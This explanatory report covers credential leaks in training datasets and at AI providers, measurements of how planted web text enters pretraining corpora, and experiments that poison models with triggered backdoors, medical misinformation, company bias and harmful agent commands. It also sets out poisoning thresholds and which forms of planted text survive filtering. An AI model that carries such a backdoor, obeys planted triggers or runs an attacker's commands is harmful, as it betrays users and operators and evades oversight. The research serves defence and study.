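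As with Cursor's traces, a credential in a dataset gives anyone who reads it the owner's permissions elsewhere. For example, a GitHub token left in a file may let anyone who downloads the dataset change the owner's software, which other people then install. Truffle Security found 223 GitHub tokens with full write permission and 318 that could be used to replace packaged software on Docker Hub, where developers download it. It also found 237 tokens with write permission on Hugging Face itself, which may let someone who reads one public dataset alter another.

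The scan also found a leaked key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. An employee or contractor of a Brazilian lending company had apparently pasted code containing the key into a chatbot conversation. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public research dataset, and other users republished it about 18 times. Deleting the original would have left those copies in place, so the only effective remedy was to cancel the key.

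Many of the credentials open nothing important. Of 3,343 working AWS keys, 907 could list the owner's storage buckets. The scan also found 8,594 working database logins, but many of the databases had names that suggested tutorials, and the median database running MongoDB, a common database system, held only 2.8 megabytes. Truffle Security checked sizes and settings without opening the contents, so it could not tell directly which databases mattered. A few could plainly matter, including the largest, which held 617.7 gigabytes, and one tied to a US defence contractor.

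Truffle Security found more than twice as many working credentials in The Stack v3, a collection of public GitHub code assembled for training models, as it did on Hugging Face (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). The 58.5 billion files scanned in The Stack v3 contained about 9 working credentials per million, compared with nearly 1,200 per million on Hugging Face. Neither the totals nor the rates show which platform's users are more careless, because a Hugging Face file averages about 41 megabytes and can contain thousands of smaller documents, while a GitHub file is usually a single piece of code.

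The company also concludes that leaks on GitHub are denser than ever, because it found 3.72 working credentials per million files last changed in 2014 and 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025. But it tested all the credentials in July 2026, when owners had had about twelve years to cancel keys from 2014 and little more than one to cancel those from 2025. The older files would therefore contain fewer working keys even if programmers had always leaked them at the same rate. Some of the rise may be real, but this measurement cannot separate it from the effect of cancellations.

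Cancellation does seem slow. The median working credential in The Stack had been public for 784 days. For *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys from datasets, code and other public sources in August 2026. All had worked when the company first found them, and 88% still did. Of the working keys, 768, or about 8%, gave full control of a company's AWS account, including any buckets in it. If the insurer's contractor had published such a key, anyone holding it could have switched off write protection on the bucket of claim letters.

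### Testing whether anyone takes the data

Most scans that find an open store cannot show whether anyone has abused it. The security company Rapid7 found an exception in Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer. When a stranger loads a model onto an open Ollama server, the model's name stays in a list that anyone can read. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers (55%) in Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 had signs of outside access. Strangers may have used the other 45% too, since using a model that is already there adds nothing to the list. Ollama servers run models and don't usually store an organisation's documents, so the figure cannot be assumed to hold for vector databases.

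Planted credentials provide more direct evidence. A canary token is a working key that opens nothing of value and alerts its maker when someone uses it. rud.is' *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) describes two researchers who put such keys in configuration files on decoy servers. But such decoys can miss more careful intruders. Yaben and colleagues ran a medical-image honeypot for 324 days and found that most visitors who tested the connection never tried to take anything, possibly because they recognised the honeypot as a fake.

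Dragos, an industrial security company, used canary tokens on AI providers' own systems. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos researchers put the tokens in about two million prompts and found three breached providers. The prompts went to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Dragos* that each prompt contained keys, web links and passwords that existed nowhere else. If somebody used one, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read and which service had received it.

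None of the three hacked providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about two hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to create new users. Two hundred keys from two million prompts is only 0.01%, but because the attackers took every Dragos request in those periods, they almost certainly stole other customers' requests to the same provider too. If the insurer were one of those customers, the attackers would also have got passages from its vector database, since RAG software puts those passages in prompts.

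Some of the stolen requests used a zero data retention setting, under which a provider promises not to routinely keep prompts after answering them. The setting limits what a later intruder can find in storage, but someone already inside the provider's systems can copy a prompt as it arrives.

The used links are weaker evidence of theft than the used keys. Dragos found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news digest, reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later explained that its security monitoring had collected links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. It did so even for requests marked for zero retention, which was a privacy failure but could happen without theft. A single login with a planted key could also be innocent, since Truffle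 Security logs in with the keys it finds to check whether they work, but attempts to create new users on somebody else's account are much harder to explain as such a check.

Dragos, UpGuard, HiddenLayer, Truffle Security and most of the other companies that publish such scans sell security products. This gives them a reason to lead with the largest number they can defend and to study products where they expect to find problems. It does not make their counts false, and several of the companies published details that weakened their own headlines, such as HiddenLayer's note about the Rust server and Truffle Security's about tutorial databases.

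Companies with the opposite interest also support Dragos's findings. OpenRouter, an aggregator like 302.ai, removed three of its providers after its own investigation. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). One provider, Together, which had no commercial reason to falsely confirm a leak, then disclosed that prompts had leaked from its systems in June and July, as Yang (2026) reports in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*.

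## Measurements of how manipulated web pages enter training data

Pretraining text comes mostly from the public web, so anyone who owns a web page, or can add a sentence to someone else's, may end up supplying part of a pretraining corpus (the text a developer trains on). A crawler, which is a program that copies web pages, must visit while the planted text is on the page, and the text must then survive the developer's cleaning before training. Researchers have measured both steps, partly by examining real crawls and partly by simulation.

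### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made the early measurements in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, which studied ten image datasets that consist only of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, with a caption for each. Storing the images would be expensive and might breach copyright, so publishers leave each user to download them, perhaps years after the publisher compiled the list. By then, some website owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy a lapsed name and put different images at the old addresses.

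Lapsed domains hosted 0.29% to 6.48% of the images in the ten datasets, with the highest share in the oldest one. Not all of these domains were for sale, but $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000.

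Carlini's team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and answered every request for an image with "not found". Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that such an attack had already happened, looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements.

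The second attack targets Wikipedia, which asks developers to download periodic snapshots instead of crawling its pages. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the bad version permanently. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when each one will be copied. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed changes could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They did not test the attack on live articles, and Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on thousands of them, so these figures are better read as upper limits.

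Publishers of six of the ten datasets now provide hashes of the original images, and the most popular download program has added an option to check them. Three large datasets published after the warning, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because websites routinely resize and recompress them. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who checked would have had to discard the other 62%, nearly all of them probably harmless. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a day while editors reverted vandalism. They notified Wikipedia but reported no change to its snapshots.

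### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for the openly published Olmo 3 models. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an attacker with no more access than any other visitor could reach the Common Crawl portion by posting comments under articles and blog posts.

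They estimated the chance p that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends with planted text in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities.

| Step | Probability | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts outside comments | 0.034 | Counted pages with comment sections in a real crawl |
| The comment survives text extraction | 0.719 | Simulated on copies of those pages |
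| The page survives filtering | 0.055 | Simulated with Dolma 3's published filters |

The product is p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n planted documents in the corpus has to try about n/p pages. Earlier training experiments planted backdoors with about 250 documents, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.00134) to plant that many.

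For the first step, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for traces of comment software. In copies of the pages, they then replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs of about 37 words each. A program extracted the main text from each page, discarding menus and other clutter, and the filters selected which pages to keep. The researchers posted comments only on test websites they ran themselves, to avoid harming real ones.

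The figure of 190,000 overstates the work an attack would take, because it counts pages picked at random, 96.6% of which have no comment section. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300, successful posts.

Posting the comments would be harder than the first probability suggests, because that probability measures whether a page has comments, not whether a stranger can add one. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that worked without an account. That count lists more pages with comments than the main scan examined in total, and the two are hard to reconcile, so the 23% is a rough guide. Spam filters and moderators would stop more posts, but the researchers could not see those defences from the crawled pages. If filters and moderators removed nine comments in ten, the attacker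 would need about 63,000 attempts on pages with open forms, which automated posting could still manage.

The filters were the largest obstacle after the shortage of comment sections, but the planted text was rarely the reason they removed a page. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes rules of the kind used, which reject documents that are very short or very long, contain too few letters, or are highly repetitive. In Graf's simulation, 28.8% of pages passed such rules, 40.4% of those passed a test for English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, a small model that scores how useful a page looks for training. All three filters assess the whole page, so a short comment is kept or removed along with the article above it.

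Of the same pages, 7.2% passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not noticeably improve the pass rate either. The filters did not check whether comments were true, and one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed them all.

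Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more than all of Wikipedia. An attacker would have to post on every page with a comment section to reach that share, so it is an upper limit. Their estimate also depends on one set of filters, and commercial developers' crawlers and filters may behave differently.

There is little sign so far that people use comments this way. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 release for instructions aimed at AI models. They confirmed 12,075 on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Only 220 of the instructions (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, while website operators had placed 80.6%. But the search relied on typical phrases for overriding a model's instructions, so it would have missed a false claim written as an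 ordinary comment.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

An attacker could also put text on other people's pages by buying advertisements in bulk. Graf's team found that this does not work for ads that automated networks place. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text from advertisers. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the ad loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

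Some crawlers run the code, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most ad slots then filled, but 75.9% of the ads appeared in separate frames whose contents code on the surrounding page cannot access. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but this text was Google's topic suggestions and stray program code. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page as ordinary text.

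After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase, paragraph by paragraph, planted documents that had passed the filters. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. A trigger followed by garbled characters survived in only 1.2%. In a third test, with harmful answers attached to a trigger, 70% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors of these kinds, because the model drops the trigger when it cleans up the text. A false statement about how long the insurer's customers have to report storm damage would probably survive in most cases.

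The figure of 190,000 attempts is also less reliable because it combines a count of 250 documents from backdoor experiments with an inclusion estimate based on fluent questions and answers. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant an ordinary false belief, and a backdoor's strange text may get through the pipeline less often than a fluent comment.

### What anti-AI tools have put into the archives

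Some people who object to AI companies copying their work deliberately feed bad data to crawlers, so researchers can trace real planted text instead of simulating it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced three tools used for this. Poison Fountain serves text and program code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages.

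In Common Crawl's six releases from January to June 2026, the researchers verified 564 different documents from three websites that members of online communities had identified as serving generated text. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them and Poison Fountain for 14. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so the count does not show how many ordinary website owners have gotten such text into the archive. Five other sites that the researchers checked had contributed nothing, one of them because it blocked AI crawlers.

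Zhang and colleagues then reproduced the filters of three text corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. They ran these filters on new output from the tools and, for comparison, on genuine text. The table gives the share of documents that passed every stage.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
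| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters remove more of Poison Fountain's prose than of ordinary English web text, while C4's remove nearly the same share of each. The poisoned prose has a higher pass rate than the full sample of real web pages under both sets of filters, but these filters keep only English, and only 28.1% of the real pages were in English. Among the real English pages, the pass rates would be about 31% for FineWeb and 54% for C4.

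Even FineWeb's advantage has little to do with the errors. Most removals came from a rule that requires the majority of words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain's prose often looks like technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removes genuine documentation even more often. Formatting mattered just as much for tarpits. When the researchers rebuilt the pages of one homemade tarpit, 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters. After they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

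The filters were weakest on code. Human reviewers found faults such as broken logic in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. The filters of StarCoder2, a model for writing programs, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the reviewed samples that passed, 65.2% were faulty, so filtering barely changed the proportion. However, StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories, not web crawls, so the poisoned code would enter such a dataset only if somebody uploaded it to those repositories. The researchers did not observe this happening.

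Hugging Face built FineWeb from Common Crawl releases up to June 2025, two of which contained 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze. Zhang and colleagues searched the corresponding parts of FineWeb, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36 pages. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second. This is the only case in these studies where researchers followed planted text from a live website into a published training corpus without simulating any step.

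The discovery also provides a small check on the simulation. The reproduced FineWeb filters had passed 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, and at that rate about one page in 36 would get through, as one did. A true rate of 1% or 8% could easily have produced the same result, so the check rules out only large errors. A single page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model, though the researchers did not train one to test this.

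### Text that already gets through in bulk

Older kinds of unwanted text have entered corpora in much larger quantities. A different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), estimated in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* that spam for gambling, pornography and similar services had polluted 2–3% of the Chinese content in mC4, the multilingual version of C4. On one news page, the article was normal, but the text before and after it repeated a gambling phrase 67 times. Like a planted comment, the spam entered the corpus as part of a page that otherwise looked worth keeping.

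Governments can get text into training data by publishing it openly, without hiding it on other people's pages. This is not manipulation of a data store, but it shows how much text from interested parties ordinary filters accept. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. State media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters had started to block crawlers.

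An overall percentage can also understate how common such text is on a particular subject. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in another corpus, CulturaX, matched media coordinated by the Chinese state, but the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. An attacker's pages on a narrow topic, such as one insurer's claims rules, could likewise make up a large share of the text on that topic, because few other pages would cover it.

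Some developers therefore filter by source as well as by form. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports using blacklists of domains known for disinformation. A blacklist can remove a propaganda site even if its articles are well written, but it won't remove a false comment on a respectable news site. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately, which would address this problem but lose some genuine discussion.

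## Experiments: training models on manipulated records

To test whether planted text that survives crawling and filtering changes a model's behaviour, researchers add manipulated records to a training set, train a model on it and compare it with one trained on clean data. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple behaviour. It is less clear how much of that behaviour remains after the clean training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and whether larger models lose more or less of it.

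### From a record to a behaviour

A training program feeds text to the model in batches, often of a million tokens or more. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. It averages the loss over the batch and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average. This adjustment does not depend on whether a record is true or who wrote it, so a planted record affects the weights just as a genuine one does, and usually more if its text was hard to predict.

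How much a planted record affects the model depends on the other records in the training data. Thousands of clean records with a different answer to the same question would counteract it, but if no clean record resembles it, nothing counteracts it directly.

Suppose a model only counts how often each output follows each input in its training data. If an input occurs n times and output y follows it n_y times, the average loss for that input is −Σ (n_y/n) log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to y. This loss is smallest when p_y = n_y/n, so the model does best by reproducing the proportions in its data.

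If an attacker plants 250 records that pair a never-seen trigger with some output, that output follows the trigger every time it occurs, so the model gives it with probability 250/250, or 100%. The result is the same with a million clean records or a billion, because none of them contains the trigger. If the attacker instead plants 250 false answers to an ordinary question that a million clean records answer correctly, the model gives the false answer with probability 250/1,000,250, or about 0.025%.

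This illustration is not an established account of how large models learn. A counting model would learn a backdoor from a single record and never forget it, but real models need more examples and partly lose what they learned as they train on other text. Real models also use the same weights for many inputs, so a record about one subject can change answers about another. Still, the illustration suggests that the number of planted records should matter most when the clean data has no relevant examples, and their share should matter most when it has many.

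### Nonsense after a trigger

In early experiments, researchers planted a fixed share of the training data. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. In the simplest test, the planted text was conversations in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was a string of random characters. The researchers then used clean post-training to turn the pretrained models into assistants, first fine-tuning them on good answers and then training them on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Afterwards, poisoned models still replied with nonsense to up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their replies were no more garbled than those of clean models.

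NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would take 11 billion tokens, or several million documents, which might put such a model out of an attacker's reach. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, tested whether a share of the training data is the right measure of how much poison an attack needs.

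They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set. To separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. Running every combination three times produced 72 models.

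Each planted document opened with a passage from a genuine one, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The rise exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold drop in their share made no noticeable difference.

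The earlier results agree with this when shares of the training data are converted to token counts. Zhang and colleagues found that 0.001% of their training data, or a million tokens, was enough for the nonsense attack, while a tenth of that, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. In Souly's experiments, 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) were enough, but 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) were not. The planted texts differed in form, so the match is rough, but the threshold in both sets of experiments lies between 100,000 and a million tokens.

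Souly and colleagues then planted examples that taught a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing power, they resumed the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples used in training. The main exception was that packing many of them into the same batch raised the number needed. The program adjusts the weights once per batch, so ten examples in one batch produce one adjustment instead of the ten they would produce in separate batches. Souly and colleagues suggest this as the reason but did not test it. If they are right, ordinary shuffling helps the attacker by spreading out the planted examples.

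### False claims and biased preferences

Unlike a backdoor, a false claim could reach anyone who asks about the subject, but the clean data usually contains true statements that contradict it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a public training corpus, with articles containing medical misinformation. They found that models became more likely to repeat medical errors even when these articles supplied only 0.001% of the tokens.

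According to Alber and colleagues' supplement, GPT-3.5 wrote 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. The main runs trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens of text, and a larger model had 4 billion weights and was trained on 104.7 billion tokens. The researchers judged harm by reading hundreds of passages that the models had written about medical terms.

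The first experiments used much larger doses than 0.001%. The supplement shows that they were 0.5% or 1% of all training tokens. The technology news site TechSpot describes them as 0.5% or 1% of the relevant information on a medical field, which would be far less, because documents mentioning the study's 60 medical topics made up only about 4.5% of The Pile. The models trained on these doses also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the false articles had not covered, which a counting model could not do because it treats every input separately.

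The evidence at 0.001% is weaker than the headline suggests. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at this dose contained wrong information, but small models make medical errors even without poisoning. Carew, who reviewed the paper for clinicians, gives a more useful figure, an increase of about 5% over unpoisoned models (P = 0.038). If the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 4% of such experiments. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. The results at larger doses make it plausible that false articles can spread errors, but the exact effect of the smallest dose is uncertain.

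Alber's team estimated that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, again for under $100. This assumes that poisoned text must stay at 0.001% of the training data as training sets grow. If the number of articles mattered instead, as it did for Souly's backdoors, far fewer would be enough. 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is about 1,700 such articles.

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments would get into a training corpus, also trained models on planted text. Their results help to show whether the effect depends on the share or the number of planted texts. They used short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 texts, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability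 to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

| Weights in the model | Planted share 0.001% | Planted share 0.1% | Planted share 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
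| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest share, 0.001%, larger models seem more easily biased largely because they saw more planted text. Graf's team trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so that share means 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 shifted the 709-million-weight model by 11.1, although the larger model saw eleven times as much text overall. The amount of planted text therefore predicts the shift much better than its share does, for a preference as well as for a backdoor.

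This is a little surprising, since the web contains plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps little of it answers the questions that Graf's team planted, in which case the clean data hardly contradicted the planted answers. A fact that thousands of pages state in the same words might be much harder to override, but these experiments did not test such a fact.

The bias also levelled off at around 20 points, so even the most heavily poisoned models favoured the planted company only about 73% of the time. Graf's score compares the probabilities of two ready-made answers, so a model can count as biased without recommending the planted company when a user asks an open question.

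### Commands that an agent runs

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because software carries out the commands it writes. Hu and colleagues tested whether planted web text could make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them planted. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing tasks correctly.

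They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, in this case file paths containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker putting them there. The researchers also compared two kinds of planted document. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Others described the link between trigger and command in prose, for example in what looked like technical notes, without showing an agent.

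| Trigger | Planted documents | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | Prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | Prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary file path | Imitated conversations | – | – | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Imitated conversations | – | – | 0.0% |

The figures give the share of test prompts on which the finished agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. This share can be high even when most attempts fail. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8% would be enough to produce the 92.7%, so the figure does not mean that the agent obeys the trigger nine times in ten. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is reasonable for a command that takes over a computer.

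The prose documents worked better than the imitated conversations and are also harder to filter out. Hu's team suggests that the model learns a way of responding from the conversations, which clean post-training overwrites with its own examples, but learns something more like a fact from the prose, which nothing in later training corrects. Post-training even helped the attack. The success rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents write commands. It learned the format in the first round of clean fine-tuning, and success with the ordinary trigger jumped to 92.0%. The two later stages barely changed that rate.

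Poisoned agents wrote the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples on versions of the tasks without the trigger. They also scored as well as clean agents on ordinary tests.

A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, far more than in Souly's experiments. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try some 370 million web pages to get that many into a corpus. Hu's team also tested smaller amounts, but only with the rare string and one run at each level. With 2,500 documents, ten times Souly's 250, the agent wrote the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. With 0.01% planted, twenty times as many documents, the rate was only 0.8%, so chance clearly plays a part. At 0.1%, the single run in this series reached 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%. Nobody has shown how the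 more dangerous ordinary trigger performs with a few thousand documents.

### Which behaviours survive clean training

The pretraining experiments that included clean post-training all tried a planted share of 0.1%, which allows a rough comparison of goals.

| Planted behaviour | Largest model | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger (Zhang) | 7 billion weights | On up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
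| Repeating the prompt after a trigger (Zhang) | 7 billion | More text leaked than with a handwritten attack on a clean model, except at the smallest size |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger (Zhang) | 7 billion | No measurable increase |
| Preferring one company, no trigger (Graf) | 1.3 billion | 2.6 percentage points |
| Running a harmful command after a trigger (Hu) | 4 billion | 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts, depending on the trigger |

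Nonsense is probably the easiest goal because producing it takes no skill, and ordinary training examples never show how to respond to an unseen trigger. Post-training data does contain many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counteract the third behaviour in the table. The counting model predicts this pattern, but Zhang and colleagues offer another possible reason. When the trigger followed a harmful request, their poisoned models often produced incoherent text. These models had received only 5% of a normal training run and may have been too weak to write a harmful answer, which a stronger model might manage.

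Zhang's team also contrasts its result with earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which researchers fine-tuned a backdoor into a finished model and found that safety training did not remove it. An attacker who can fine-tune a model has far more control than one who can only post text on the web.

The prompt-repeating behaviour matters to an organisation like the insurer because it means that manipulated training data can cause a data leak. If the insurer's provider had trained on planted text of this kind, someone who knew the trigger might get the assistant to print the retrieved claims material in its prompt instead of summarising or withholding it as it normally would.

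Souly and colleagues tested how well targeted clean examples remove a backdoor. They had fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger, and they then trained these models further on German questions with English answers. With at least 100 such examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%. For Pythia, similar training with 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would not know which examples to write. General clean text worked more slowly. Part of Pythia's backdoor lasted through at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary pretraining, and how quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had spread the planted examples.

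The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu's experiments, larger models kept more of the planted behaviour, but in Graf's, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests with good answers) removed more of the bias from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Chance may account for much of what remained in those two, since clean models of different sizes also differed from one another by up to five points after tuning. The overall decline is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared with all three formats Graf's team used for the planted text. With the most natural format, which had no labels marking question and answer, no shift remained in the model with 1.3 billion weights. In Alber's study, by contrast, instruction tuning did not reduce the medical errors, according to TechSpot.

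*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* studied fine-tuning across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. This could fit both Hu's result and Graf's. If larger models learn more from each example, they pick up planted behaviour faster, but also clean examples that teach something different. Something in Graf's tuning data, which consisted of ordinary chats and safety examples, may have conflicted with the planted preferences, while nothing in Hu's clean data seems to have conflicted with the planted command. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the largest model in the pretraining comparison above has only 7 billion weights.

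### Poisoned fine-tuning files and changed labels

An attacker who can write to a fine-tuning file has less reason to worry about later training, because fine-tuning is often the last stage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. The planted examples taught the models to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of planted examples the attack needed changed little as the clean part of the file grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

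For the switch to German, it took between 50 and 90 planted examples to raise the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 above 80%, whatever the size of the file. The insurer's file of 50,000 examples falls within the range tested. If the result carried over, a contractor who had written a few thousand of those examples could hide a backdoor in fewer than a hundred of them. The number does depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In files of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. A customer of a fine-tuning service may not know which learning rate the provider uses.

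The experiments on harmful requests made the attacker's task somewhat easier than it might be in practice. For every planted example, the researchers included a similar request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, which taught the model to answer such requests only when the trigger was present. A real fine-tuning file might contain few such refusals, and a model trained on it might answer harmful requests even without the trigger, which the owner would be more likely to notice.

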